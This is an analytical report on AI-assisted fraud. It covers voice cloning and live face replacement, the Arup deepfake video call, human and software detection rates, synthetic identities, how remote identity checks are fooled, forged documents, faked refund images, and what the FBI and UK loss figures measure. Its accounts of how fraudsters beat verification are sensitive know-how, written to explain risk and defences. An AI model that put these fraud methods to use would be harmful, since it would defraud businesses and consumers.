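To clone a voice, a fraudster needs a recording of it, such as a voicemail greeting or an interview on YouTube. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes the usual method. Software converts the recording into a list of numbers that represent how the speaker sounds. A speech model uses those numbers and a typed sentence to work out how the sentence should sound in that voice, and a sound generator turns the result into audio. The model has already been trained on many hours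 of other people's speech, so it needs the recording only to match the speaker's voice.

A few seconds of speech can be enough to clone a voice. In *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, King (2026) discusses VALL-E, a system that works from a three-second sample, but doubts that so little speech captures everything about a speaker. VALL-E couldn't reproduce a Scottish accent, for example, so it probably falls back on the voices in its training data. Noise in the sample can also end up in the clone. These limits offer little protection to a chief executive who gives long interviews, because a fraudster can take a better sample from them.

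Voice conversion lets a fraudster speak during a call while software changes the voice and keeps the words, which avoids the awkward pauses of typing every reply. The software has to convert the speech in short slices, before the speaker finishes the sentence. *MeanVC* (2025) collects 160 milliseconds of speech and needs another 52 to convert it, so the listener hears everything about a fifth of a second late. *Zero-VC* (2026) reduces the built-in wait to 20 milliseconds. Ordinary calls also have some lag, so the delay is weak evidence of a fake voice.

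The rhythm of speech is a better clue. Live voice conversion leaves the fraudster's own timing almost unchanged, as King explains, so a close colleague might notice that a caller with the boss's voice doesn't talk the way the boss does.

### Replacing a face during a call

Live face replacement software processes video one frame at a time. It finds the fraudster's face, measures its position and expression, draws the impersonated person's face to match, and blends it into the picture. At 30 frames a second, it has about 33 milliseconds for each frame. If it falls behind, the picture stutters or the lips go out of sync with the voice.

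A faked face is most likely to show visible errors when something unusual happens, such as a hand passing in front of it or a turn to full profile. Asking a caller to do one of these things is worth trying, but a caller who passes may still be a fake made with better software. Poor video quality also hides errors. But faking picture and sound together creates more chances for mismatches between them, so King expects software to detect these fakes more easily than faked sound alone.

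A fraudster can avoid these difficulties by preparing the video in advance, and that may be what happened in the best-known case.

### The Arup video call

In January 2024, Arup, a London-based engineering and design firm, lost HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to fraud through its Hong Kong office. The fraud began with a phishing message to an employee in the finance department, according to the South China Morning Post.

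The employee was suspicious at first but joined a video call in which all the other participants were fake. They appeared to be the firm's UK-based chief financial officer and several other members of staff. Dezeen reports that they looked and sounded like people the employee knew, which overcame the employee's doubts. The fake chief financial officer asked for transfers to five Hong Kong bank accounts, and the employee made 15 transfers averaging about US$1.7 million each.

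The employee discovered the fraud only after contacting headquarters about the matter. All the money was gone by the time the police received a report on January 29, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). When the police announced the case in February, they did not name the company and had made no arrests. It is unclear whether Arup recovered any of the money.

The use of AI in the Arup fraud is well established, but live face replacement is not. Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m* reports Arup's confirmation "that fake voices and images were used". Tech Monitor reports that Baron Chan, a senior police officer, believed the fraudsters had downloaded videos of the real people beforehand and added fake voices. If Chan is right, the people on the screen probably couldn't have answered an unexpected question.

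The employee was right to be suspicious and to want to see the people involved. But the call came from whoever had sent the message, so it could not confirm that the message was genuine.

### Fake executives and fake lawyers

In November 2026, American prosecutors announced charges against three people over a similar but larger scheme. The prosecutors allege that the three used AI to impersonate executives and lawyers and took about $129 million from companies between 2024 and 2026 (Woollacott, 2026, *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud*).

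Heaton (2026), in *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer*, describes a fraud that uses two voices. Someone who sounds like the managing director rings the accounts department about a confidential deal and says the firm's lawyers will be in touch. Then a "lawyer" calls with the bank details. The demand for secrecy discourages the employee from asking colleagues, and the second call seems to confirm the first. A British technology company reportedly lost about $11.5 million, and a hospital system in Missouri nearly $5 million. No court has convicted any of the three defendants on these charges, and lawyers for one deny the allegations.

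*Italy's top bank hit by an AI messaging scam* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a fraud costing an Italian bank nearly €100 million also involved a fake lawyer, whom the bank's chairman believed was real. The headline's mention of AI doesn't by itself establish that anyone cloned a voice.

In July 2024, a caller tried to defraud Ferrari by imitating its chief executive's voice, apparently with AI. The caller told another executive about a secret acquisition, but hung up when the executive asked which book the chief executive had recommended a few days earlier.

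### Callers who pose as a bank or a shop

Shoppers are much more likely to get a call from someone posing as their bank's fraud team or a shop's customer service, about a suspicious $80 order or a refund, than from a fake finance chief. These callers don't need to clone a particular person's voice, because customers don't know what the real staff sound like. AI can still give them a fluent voice in the customer's language and, combined with a language model, hold the whole conversation.

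In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) cite experiments in which ViKing, an automated caller, got people to reveal sensitive information at substantial rates. In their own listening test, 22 people heard the openings of 16 scam calls about bank fraud, tax, lotteries and prizes. AI voices read half of them, and human speakers read the same scripts for the other half. Listeners correctly identified the voice as AI or human only 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

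That result is hard to generalise from, since the test used only two AI voices and two human readers. Most listeners mistook five of the eight human recordings for AI, so the readers may have sounded stilted. The test does show that hesitations and "ums" are poor evidence that a caller is human, because the researchers wrote them into the scripts for both the AI voices and the human readers.

Caller ID is also unreliable, and faking it doesn't require AI. Until police shut it down in November 2022, a website called iSpoof let paying users display a real bank's number when calling that bank's customers.

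### How well people detect fakes

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 56 studies. According to the summary in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), the 86,155 participants correctly told real from fake 55.5% of the time overall and 62% of the time for audio, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. For faces alone, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) found an accuracy of 62.2%, even in experiments designed to help people do better.

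Müller and Choong also ran the largest listening test so far, an online game in which people judged clips from 138 speech systems and from real speakers. It repeated a smaller game from 2021.

| Test | Listeners | Correct on AI voices | Correct on real voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game, 2021 | 472 | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Müller and Choong, 2026 | 1,768 | 71.2% | 64.1% |
| Barrington and colleagues, 2025 | 300 | 60.8% | 67.4% |

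Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of real speech but no worse at detecting fakes. But their figures suggest that listeners also found it harder to tell the two apart. If listeners had only grown more suspicious, they would have called more clips of both kinds fake, and so caught more of the fakes. Instead, they caught slightly fewer. Some of the change may come from the clips, since the 2026 game used newer collections of real speech.

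Accuracy also differed between systems. Listeners in the 2026 game were right only 61.3% of the time for voices from commercial services. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found almost the same result using clones of 220 people's voices made with ElevenLabs, a commercial service.

In fraud, whether a clone sounds like the person it imitates may matter more than whether listeners can tell it is AI. Barrington and colleagues played pairs of clips to another 304 listeners and asked whether both voices belonged to the same person. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners thought they were hearing one person about 80% of the time. They rarely mistook two different people with similar voices for one person.

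Knowing the speaker may not help much. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which people who knew a professor recognised a clone of the professor's voice only 37% of the time. Training has modest effects at best. In the 2026 game, accuracy among players who learned the answer after every clip rose from 67% in their first five rounds to 71% after 15, and some of that gain may only reflect who kept playing. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed listeners' brain activity but not their accuracy.

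### Why a real call may go differently

People in these experiments know that some of the voices are fake, and judging them is their only task. Someone who answers a scam call is thinking about the caller's story of missing money or a boss's deal, so Barrington and colleagues expect them to pay less attention to the voice and to be fooled more often. Phone lines also remove some of the detail in a voice, including detail that might expose a clone.

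There is little evidence that pressure makes people worse at spotting cloned voices and faces, though it seems likely. Gohsen and colleagues gave 30 people a light memory task while they judged cloned newsreaders, and the task did not generally reduce their accuracy. But a memory task is much less stressful than a caller saying that your savings are disappearing, so the experiment doesn't show how fear affects accuracy.

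On a live call, unlike with a recording, the listener can ask questions. Barrington and colleagues suggest asking open-ended ones, because people in their experiments judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately. But Bhatti and colleagues cite research in which people often went along with scam calls even after voicing suspicion, and the Arup employee did much the same.

### Automatic detectors meet unfamiliar voices

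Under good conditions, software is much better than people at detecting fake speech. The detector in Müller and Choong's game was right 94.5% of the time. But its accuracy fell to about 84% on a family of newer speech systems that work like language models, and other detectors have done much worse on voices unlike those in their training data.

Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a deepfake speech detector in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*. They reported its equal error rate, which is the error rate when the detector's strictness is set so that the share of fakes it misses equals the share of real voices it wrongly flags. The rate was 0.83% on speech from the systems it had trained on and 24.84% on 326 clips that included speech from eight unfamiliar systems.

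If a bank's customers received 1,000 calls, ten of them from cloned voices, the detector would probably catch all ten at the lower error rate and wrongly flag about eight genuine calls. At the higher error rate, it would miss two or three clones and flag about 246 genuine calls, and customers would soon ignore its warnings.

Other tests have produced similar drops. One detector configuration in *Textual Acoustic Grounding for Generalizable LLM-Based Deepfake Voice Detection* (2026) scored 99.44% on familiar material and 54.95% on recordings gathered from the real world, using a measure that combines missed fakes and false alarms. According to King, this happens because detectors rely too heavily on faint traces left by a particular sound generator, and a new generator leaves different ones. Some detectors had also learned to use the silence at the start and end of clips, because the real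 recordings in a popular test collection had more of it.

Better training can fix some of these weaknesses. Background noise raised the error rate of the detector tested by Hong and colleagues to 16.24%, but training it on noisy speech lowered the rate to 2.55%. In *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation*, Cui, Zhu and Meng (2026) report a detector with an average equal error rate of 1.51% on three well-known test collections. Those collections all date from 2022 or earlier, though, so the result can't show how well the detector works on fake voices made in 2026.

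### Checks that don't depend on the voice

The simplest defence is to hang up, find the supposed caller's number independently and call back. A fraudster who has copied the finance chief's voice normally still can't answer the finance chief's phone. The Arup employee uncovered the fraud by contacting headquarters, and doing so before the first transfer would probably have prevented the loss.

Calling back works only if the number comes from somewhere the caller doesn't control, such as the back of a bank card or the company's own directory. A number the caller reads out is useless, as is one from a fake store's contact page. Calling back also takes time, which is why fraudsters insist that a deal is urgent or secret. A company can remove that pressure by making the call compulsory, so that an employee who rings the boss is following a rule rather than accusing anyone of lying.

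Families can agree on a word that a relative must give when asking for money in an emergency. It costs nothing, and a recording of someone's voice won't reveal it unless they have said it aloud. But a frightened parent may forget to ask, or may accept the excuse that the caller is too upset to remember. If the family shares the word by email, a thief who gets into the account can find it. A question about something recent and private, like the one at Ferrari, needs no preparation, but the answer must not be on social media. Neither method helps with a stranger who claims to work for the bank, so the customer has to call the bank back.

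Companies can also require a second person to approve large payments. Suppose a fake call would persuade one employee in five. If two employees judged the request separately, it would persuade both only one time in 25. If the second trusted the first, the risk would stay at about one in five. Two employees on the same video call wouldn't judge independently either, because both would see the same convincing faces. The second approver should stay off the call and phone the executive personally before releasing the money.

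## Synthetic identities, forged documents and false refund claims

A bank that doubts a caller's identity can ring the customer back on a number it already has, but it has no such number for a new customer. When someone applies for a bank account, a store credit card or a marketplace seller's account, the company has to work out from a form, some photographs and a database whether the applicant exists. If a fraudster gets an invented person through that check, the account has no real owner who could complain about it.

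### How an invented person gets a credit history

The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) uses the example of Sam, a synthetic identity presented as a married 30-year-old copywriter. His address is a post office box, and the photographs on his social media accounts show other people. Only his Social Security number, which American lenders use to identify borrowers, is real. It belongs to a five-year-old child and came from a data breach.

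Sam's first application for credit will probably fail, because the credit bureau, a company that keeps records of people's borrowing, has no record of him. But the lender's enquiry causes the bureau to open a file on Sam, which serves as evidence that he exists. The fraudster keeps applying until a lender accepts, then pays Sam's bills on time for months or years while his credit limit rises. To speed this up, the fraudster can pay a stranger with good credit to add Sam to their account as an authorised user. Finally, the fraudster spends up to the limit and disappears.

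In 2013 American prosecutors charged 18 people over a ring that had worked this way for ten years. The ring had more than 7,000 synthetic identities and 25,000 credit cards, and stole over $200 million. It also set up 80 sham companies, which got card terminals from payment companies and charged the cards for goods that didn't exist. The owner of a fake store can likewise use a synthetic identity to apply for a merchant account, which AI can't supply.

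In ordinary identity theft, the fraudster borrows in the name of a real person, who usually notices and reports it fairly quickly. With Sam, only the child is likely to notice, perhaps when applying for a student loan at 18. The child must then prove who they are, because bureaus and lenders presume that the first person to use a number owns it. Sam looks like a customer who stopped paying, so the lender may write off the debt without investigating.

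Stolen identities may still be more common than synthetic ones. Socure, which sells identity checks, found that nearly 80% of fraudulent attacks in its study of American government programmes used real people's identities, according to Biometric Update's *Fraud rings exploit federal weaknesses as Washington falls behind*.

### What AI adds

The 2013 ring had to make small purchases and regular payments for thousands of people who didn't exist. The Federal Reserve now warns that fraudsters use generative AI for this kind of work, as well as to submit applications and get past face checks. AI can also write Sam's posts and draw his face. But it can't shorten the months of repayments that a good credit history requires, and stolen personal data was already cheap, with a Social Security number selling for about $1 in 2019.

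Some fraudsters use synthetic identities without first building up a repayment record. Biometric Update's *New report warns federal fraud controls are falling behind* describes a ring that, according to Socure, used AI to create 24,148 synthetic identities and made 35,894 applications in about 30 days. Many of the attacks began within 48 hours of the identity being created. Such a ring relies on finding companies that check whether an applicant looks plausible but don't ask for much history.

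Growth figures for synthetic identity fraud differ widely. The Federal Reserve cites an outside report of an eightfold rise worldwide in 2025. Mitek's *What is synthetic identity fraud* cites an estimate that American losses on unsecured credit rose from $1.80 billion in 2020 to $2.94 billion in 2025, or about 10% a year. Both could be true if the first figure mostly counts attempts that failed. Neither figure separates fraud that used AI from other fraud.

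Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes two real cases. In one, a Spanish-speaking criminal ran an invitation-only website that tested stolen credit cards and resold the ones that worked. Buyers want tested cards because banks cancel stolen ones. The criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to make the site more reliable and harder to detect, for example by spreading the tests over three outside card-checking services. Anthropic says such work would typically take a team of skilled developers.

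In the other case, someone used Claude to build parts of a working synthetic identity service. Anthropic's report gives few other details, because the text under this case repeats the card store's word for word, apparently by mistake. AI use is well established in both cases, since Anthropic could see what its customers were doing. The report gives no number of cards or identities sold, and it describes Claude as helping to build the services, not as generating the invented people.

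### The steps of a remote identity check

If the fraudster behind Sam applies for a seller's account from home, the marketplace asks for a photograph of Sam's driving licence, and software reads it and looks for signs of forgery. The marketplace then asks for a selfie and compares the face with the one on the licence. A liveness test checks that the selfie shows a person in front of the camera rather than something else, such as a printed photograph. In "active" tests the applicant has to do something, such as turn their head, while "passive" tests only analyse the images. Finally, the marketplace looks up Sam's details in a database.

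Face matching establishes only that the licence and the selfie show the same face. If the fraudster has forged a licence with their own photograph, the faces match and the liveness test correctly detects a live person. Only the document check and the database can then expose Sam. However, the company now has a picture of the fraudster's face and could recognise it if they open a second account under another name, so a fraudster with hundreds of invented people needs hundreds of faces.

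A fraudster who uses an invented or stolen face has to make it move to pass a video identity check. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) describes the problem formally. The system accepts an applicant if one function, FV, matches the selfie to the document photograph x and another, LD, detects signs of life in the video. A deepfake generator G can use x to produce a video G(x) in real time. The face in G(x) matches x, so it passes FV, and the generator can reproduce any movement the test requires, so it also passes LD.

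A fraudster can get such a video into the check in two ways. In a presentation attack, the fraudster holds something up to the camera, such as a screen playing the video. In a video injection attack, software replaces the camera's feed with the fake video. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) warns that liveness tests work against many presentation attacks but may fail against good injected video. It proposes checking whether the feed comes from a real camera, without relying on anything visible in the picture.

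The database lookup doesn't use an image, so a better deepfake doesn't help anyone pass it. But a lookup at a credit bureau may only confirm that Sam has applied for credit before. The Social Security Administration's records are a better test, because they would show that Sam's number belongs to someone with a different name and birth date. Since 2008 the agency has let paying subscribers check those details with the number holder's written consent.

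### Error rates in a government test

The US Department of Homeland Security tested commercial systems for the first three steps in its Remote Identity Validation Rally, and face matching performed best. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* describes tests of 16 systems with 1,632 volunteers. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten systems met all of the department's minimum standards and five met its stricter goals. But the median system's false match rate was 11 times higher when the impostor was demographically similar to the real person, and three systems rejected more than half of genuine users.

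Document checks did much worse. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that five of the seven systems accepted too many forgeries to meet the minimum standard. Liveness tests fell in between, and their results varied widely. Only one of 12 passive systems met the minimum standard for stopping attacks, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*.

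| System | Genuine cases rejected | Fakes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Document checker 5 | 0.6% | 13.8% |
| Document checker 4 | over 97% | over 10% |
| Passive liveness test 9 | under 0.5% | 1.7% |
| Active liveness test 5 | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| Active liveness test 2 | about 6% | 0% |

Document checker 4 accepted more than 10% of forgeries but fewer than 3% of genuine documents, so a forgery was over three times as likely to pass as a genuine document. Document checker 5 rarely rejected genuine documents but accepted about one forgery in seven. Document checker 6, the best overall, met the stricter goal for stopping forgeries and the minimum standard for accepting genuine documents.

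These rates can be multiplied only if the fraudster has to fool both checks. Document checker 5 accepts 13.8% of fakes and passive liveness test 9 accepts 1.7%, so a fraudster who has to fool both should succeed about once in 425 attempts. A fraudster who puts their own face on a forged licence only has to fool the document checker, so their chance stays at about one in seven.

The test used documents from only two states, Maryland and California, and the forgeries came through a government laboratory. The error rates therefore apply to forged documents in general and don't show how well the systems would detect AI-made ones. The liveness results cover presentation attacks, so they don't show how well the systems resist a substituted camera feed.

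Invented people got through some checks long before generative AI. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, has been applying for subsidised health insurance in the names of fictitious people. HSToday's *GAO Undercover Investigation Finds Persistent Fraud Risks in Health Insurance Subsidy Program* reports preliminary results showing that the federal marketplace approved nearly all of the fictitious applicants for 2024 and 2025, much as it had in tests for 2014 to 2016. The tests covered health insurance rather than online shopping, but they suggest that fraudsters may not need deepfakes to get through some checks.

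### Forged documents at $15 each

In February 2026, Yurii Nazarenko, a Ukrainian, pleaded guilty in New York over OnlyFake, a website that sold pictures of forged identity documents. According to *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, customers could order driving licences for all 50 American states and passports for about 56 other countries, in packages of up to 1,000. They could choose a scan or a picture of the document lying on a table. Prosecutors say these pictures let people get around identity checks at banks and cryptocurrency exchanges.

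Nazarenko's customers generated at least 10,000 documents between 2021 and 2024. At $15 each, that would come to $150,000, but Nazarenko agreed to forfeit $1.2 million in proceeds, so either the site sold far more than 10,000 documents or many customers paid much more than $15. In June 2026 the judge decided that the year Nazarenko had already spent in jail was punishment enough, according to Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*.

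The prosecutors' announcement doesn't mention AI, but Nazarenko has described its role. Cox (2026), in *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin*, reports that Nazarenko started by editing passports by hand, and a good one took up to a week. Templates made the work faster, and a website then filled in customers' details automatically. Nazarenko added generative AI only after ordinary software had automated the business, much as happened with fake stores.

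A forger who starts from a template needs AI only for smaller jobs, such as replacing a face. Generating a whole document is harder, because a real passport has fixed lettering, exact positions for each field and a patterned background, and the code at the bottom has to agree with the details above it. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026) explains that these rules leave image generators little room for error. Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, tested several families of image models and found that they could copy the general look of a document but not its structural and forensic details.

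Vinogradov concludes that people may overestimate the risk of forensically convincing forgeries. That seems fair for documents generated from scratch with the models tested in January 2026, though that was most of a year ago and image models may have improved since. The conclusion is less reassuring for altered documents. In *FantasyID*, Korshunov, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) made cards that imitate real identity documents, photographed printed copies with three devices, and found that leading forgery detectors struggled with digitally manipulated versions. A forgery also only needs to pass the checks applied to it, and the government test suggests that many of these aren't very strict.

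### Refund claims with invented damage

Buyers can use generated images against honest sellers too. Gülen (2025), in *Retailers struggle to spot AI-doctored images in refund requests*, recounts a case that Wired reported in December 2025. A buyer asked Gao Jing, a crab seller in China, for a refund and sent a video of crabs that had supposedly arrived dead. Gao noticed that the crabs had the wrong number of legs and that their sex changed between clips. The police confirmed that the video was AI-generated and detained the buyer.

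Gao knew crabs well enough to catch the mistake. Faked damage to a mug is harder to spot, because a real crack can look like almost anything. For *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 29 people who had worked for merchants or shopping platforms. The interviewees described pictures of mould on durians, cracks in the edges of shoes and a plastic phone case snapped neatly in two. One seller found that the same doctored photograph had gone to four shops.

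AI use is less certain in these cases than in Gao's, because the sellers mostly inferred it from oddities such as suspiciously regular cracks in eggshells. Some fraudsters don't use AI and instead tear the clothes or break the mirror they bought. Faking the damage with AI is more profitable because the buyer gets a refund and keeps an intact product, such as a working phone case.

Fraudsters also forge documents to support refund claims. A platform worker told Zhang and colleagues about fake chat records in which the seller seemed to have agreed to a refund. An image generator could produce a fake receipt just as easily, but a receipt for the coat itself wouldn't help much with an online shop, which can look up its own orders. A fake receipt for something the seller has no record of, such as a repair to the damaged coat, would be harder to disprove.

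### Why sellers pay small claims

Many Chinese platforms allow "refund-only" claims, in which buyers get their money back without returning the goods. The policy makes sense for a rotting durian or an item worth less than the return postage. One platform worker told Zhang and colleagues that refund-only appeals of up to 20 RMB, about $3, "are basically directly approved" and count as an internal loss.

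Suppose a seller gets ten refund claims for $4 boxes of fruit, and an employee earning $8 an hour takes 15 minutes to check each one. Checking all ten costs $20 but saves at most $4 if one claim is false, or $20 if five are. If the claims were for $80 coats, the same $20 of checking would pay for itself by stopping one false claim. A careful fraudster would therefore make many small claims instead of one large one.

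Making repeated false refund claims takes many accounts, because platforms look more closely at buyers who ask for refunds unusually often. A seller told Zhang and colleagues that a normal account's first few requests go straight through. Synthetic identities help fraudsters avoid scrutiny because each invented buyer starts with a clean record. Zhang and colleagues also report that fraudsters use AI to give such accounts a believable history of activity.

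*Chinese Man Sentenced for Using AI-Generated Rotten Fruit Images for E-Commerce Fraud* describes a man in Hunan who used 75 mobile phones and edited pictures of rotten fruit to obtain more than 16,000 RMB (just over $2,000) through false refund claims. A court sentenced him to a year in prison, and platforms treated his whole county as high-risk for a while. The source is weak because it is an unsigned web page.

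Sellers have other reasons to give in. Some buyers threaten to post the doctored pictures in a bad review, and sellers told Zhang and colleagues that platforms tend to side with the buyer. On some platforms, an automated system refunds the buyer before the seller has seen the returned goods. The buyer can then send back a counterfeit or ask the courier to bring the parcel back.

Nobody has a good count of how often buyers use AI in refund claims. The head of Forter, a fraud-detection company, told Wired that claims with AI-doctored images had risen by more than 15% worldwide during 2025. That figure measures growth but not the number of such claims. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which 57% of merchants reported more refund and policy abuse over the past year, but the survey wasn't limited to abuse involving AI. Their own interviews are good evidence of how the fraud works but can't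 show how common it is, because they chose people who had dealt with it.

Sellers who investigate often ask for a video from several angles, since an AI generator may fail to keep the damage consistent. The crab case shows that this can work, but it will probably work less well as video models improve. Most buyers also refuse to film themselves opening a parcel, and honest buyers have little reason to have done so. Some sellers put a scannable code on the product for the buyer to photograph. This ties the picture to a particular item, but a buyer who has the item can photograph it with the code in view and then use AI to add a crack.

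## What the loss figures measure

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, published in April 2026, contains the bureau's first figures on AI. People made 1,008,597 complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025 and reported losing $20.877 billion. AI came up in 22,364 of those complaints (2.2%), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of the total).

Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the AI figure, or 71%. Victims reported those losses in 4,356 complaints, an average of about $145,000 each. Companies lost $30 million to business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or a supplier to get a payment. Romance and other confidence scams cost victims $19 million. The FBI includes in this group "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, and puts losses from them at over $5 million.

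Shopping makes up a very small part of these figures. Only 609 of the complaints that mentioned AI fell under "non-payment/non-delivery", the category for goods that never arrive and sellers who never get paid, and their losses came to $3.7 million. The number may be somewhat higher, because the crime types in the FBI's AI table add up to only about 13,500 complaints, and some of the other 8,900 may concern shopping. Together, though, those 8,900 involve only about $95 million.

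### Why $893 million may be too low or too high

The FBI labels a complaint "AI related" if it mentions AI, whether or not anyone has established that the criminals used AI or that it made a difference.

The figure may be too low because victims often don't recognise a cloned voice or a chatbot, and so don't mention it in their complaints. Of the 3,780 people the FBI contacted in 2025 who were in the middle of cryptocurrency investment scams, 78% didn't even know they were being scammed. Scam insiders told Gressel and colleagues that ChatGPT was used daily. If that is typical of the trade, AI played some part in far more than the 7% of investment fraud losses where victims mentioned it.

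The FBI similarly takes the gap between total investment fraud losses of over $8 billion and the $632 million that victims linked to AI as a sign that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. But the gap would be as large if most of those scammers hadn't used AI.

The FBI's figure for AI-related losses may also be too high, because it includes any complaint that mentions AI. A complaint about a fake investment in an "AI trading robot" would count even if a person wrote the whole sales pitch. Even where scammers did use AI, they might have stolen most of the money anyway. Suppose a gang that made $10 million a year with human-written scripts starts using a chatbot and makes $11 million. If every victim's complaint mentioned AI, the FBI would record $11 million in AI-related losses, although the chatbot had added only $1 million.

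These errors run in opposite directions and their sizes are unknown, so $893 million is neither a minimum nor a maximum for what AI has added to fraud. Others often leave out this caution when they repeat the number. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* (2026) describes AI as "costing Americans nearly $893 million". AARP calls the total "AI-driven fraud" and adds that older adults lost $352 million of it. That is 39%, close to the 37% of all reported losses borne by people over 60, so AI-related complaints don't stand out by age.

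### Shopping fraud over three years

If AI were driving a surge in fake stores, the most likely place to see it would be the FBI's non-payment and non-delivery category.

| Losses reported to the FBI | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2025, complaints mentioning AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-payment/non-delivery | $310m | $785m | $503m | $3.7m |
| Credit card and check fraud | $174m | $200m | $283m | $1.8m |
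| Phishing/spoofing | $19m | $70m | $216m | $10m |
| Business email compromise | $2.95bn | $2.77bn | $3.05bn | $30m |
| Investment | $4.57bn | $6.57bn | $8.65bn | $632m |
| All complaints | $12.5bn | $16.6bn | $20.9bn | $893m |

Between 2024 and 2025, non-payment and non-delivery complaints rose by 14%, from 49,572 to 56,478, while losses fell by 36%. Complaints of all kinds rose slightly faster, by 17%. These figures are poor evidence of any surge, especially one driven by AI.

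It doesn't rule one out, though. Losses rose by 63% between 2023 and 2025. They vary widely from year to year because they depend heavily on a few large cases. The average complaint in this category involved about $6,100 in 2023, $15,800 in 2024 and $8,900 in 2025, far more than a shopper would lose on an $80 coat. The number of complaints is a steadier guide, and it rose by 12% over the two years.

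Other rows of the table also include some losses from fake stores, because the FBI assigns each complaint only one crime type. A shopper whose card details were stolen by a cloned shop might report card fraud or phishing. Card fraud complaints rose by 46% in 2025. Phishing losses were more than eleven times as high in 2025 as in 2023, even though phishing complaints fell by over a third. Those losses are some evidence of an AI surge, but a change in how people or FBI analysts classify complaints could explain part of the jump, and complaints that mentioned AI accounted for only 5% of the 2025 phishing losses.

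A bigger weakness is that people who lose small amounts rarely tell the FBI. *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017* (Morgan, 2021) reports on a survey of about 51,200 adults by the Bureau of Justice Statistics, the US government's crime statistics agency. The survey estimated that almost 2 million people had lost money in a year to fraud over products or services. Half of them lost $100 or less, and only 10% told the police. The FBI's 56,478 complaints in 2025 amount to fewer than three for every 100 victims in that estimate. The years and definitions differ, but when so few victims complain, a modest change in their willingness to do so could hide a rise in fraud or make it look as if fraud had risen when it hadn't.

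Reports collected by the FTC show about $16 billion lost to fraud of all kinds in 2025, up about 25%. People lost $3.5 billion to impostors, nearly three times as much as in 2020. That includes nearly $1 billion lost to people posing as businesses, up from $866 million a year earlier. People lost $7.9 billion to investment scams, according to AARP. Adding the FTC's total to the FBI's would count some losses twice, since some victims complain to both. The FTC's announcement doesn't give a separate figure for AI-enabled fraud.

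### What British banks record

Banks hear about more small frauds than the police do. In Morgan's survey, 31% of victims told their bank, card company or another payment firm, and 14% told the police. British banks publish figures on customers who were tricked into making a bank transfer. These figures are a better guide to small shopping scams, though they leave out card purchases.

British banks recorded 248,070 cases of this kind in 2025, up 7% from the year before, and losses of £576.4 million, up 19% (Financial Planning Today, 2026). Purchase scams made up 71% of the cases, or about 176,000, and cost £118.1 million, up 20%, an average of about £670 each. Investment scams made up 6% of the cases but cost £221.5 million, almost £15,000 each. Purchase fraud was also the most common type in a survey of victims by the Payment Systems Regulator, which oversees payments in Britain.

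British losses to purchase scams rose in the same year that losses in the FBI's closest category fell. UK Finance (2026) says criminals are using AI to "industrialise operations". Its head of economic crime, Ruth Ray, says AI lets criminals set up convincing websites quickly, according to FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms*. Both statements are plausible, but neither is based on the case counts, which don't distinguish fraud that used AI from fraud that didn't.

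The longer trend doesn't look much like a surge either. Cases fell by 20% in 2024, according to Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* (2025), so a 7% rise would still leave them about 14% below 2023. The comparison is rough because UK Finance revises its figures. It first put the 2024 transfer losses at just over £450 million, but a 19% rise to £576.4 million implies a revised figure of about £484 million. Using the original figure instead would give a rise of up to 28%.

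Figures on false identities are just as hard to interpret. Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) reports over 220,000 cases in Britain's National Fraud Database in the first half of 2026, a record for that half of the year. It also reports growing concern about synthetic identities and AI-enabled impersonation. But "false identity" cases, apparently the category closest to synthetic identities, fell by 35%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* (2026). Because the count includes only cases that someone noticed, the fall could mean that fewer criminals invented identities or that better-made ones escaped detection.

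### How $20.9 billion became $148 billion

The Consumer Federation of America, which is suing Meta over scam ads, puts Americans' actual losses to online scams and crimes in 2025 at $148.2 billion. The July update of its *The Scam Economy* (2026) multiplies the FBI's figure of $20.877 billion by 7.1. That multiplier is one divided by 0.14, based on Morgan's finding that 14% of fraud victims told the police.

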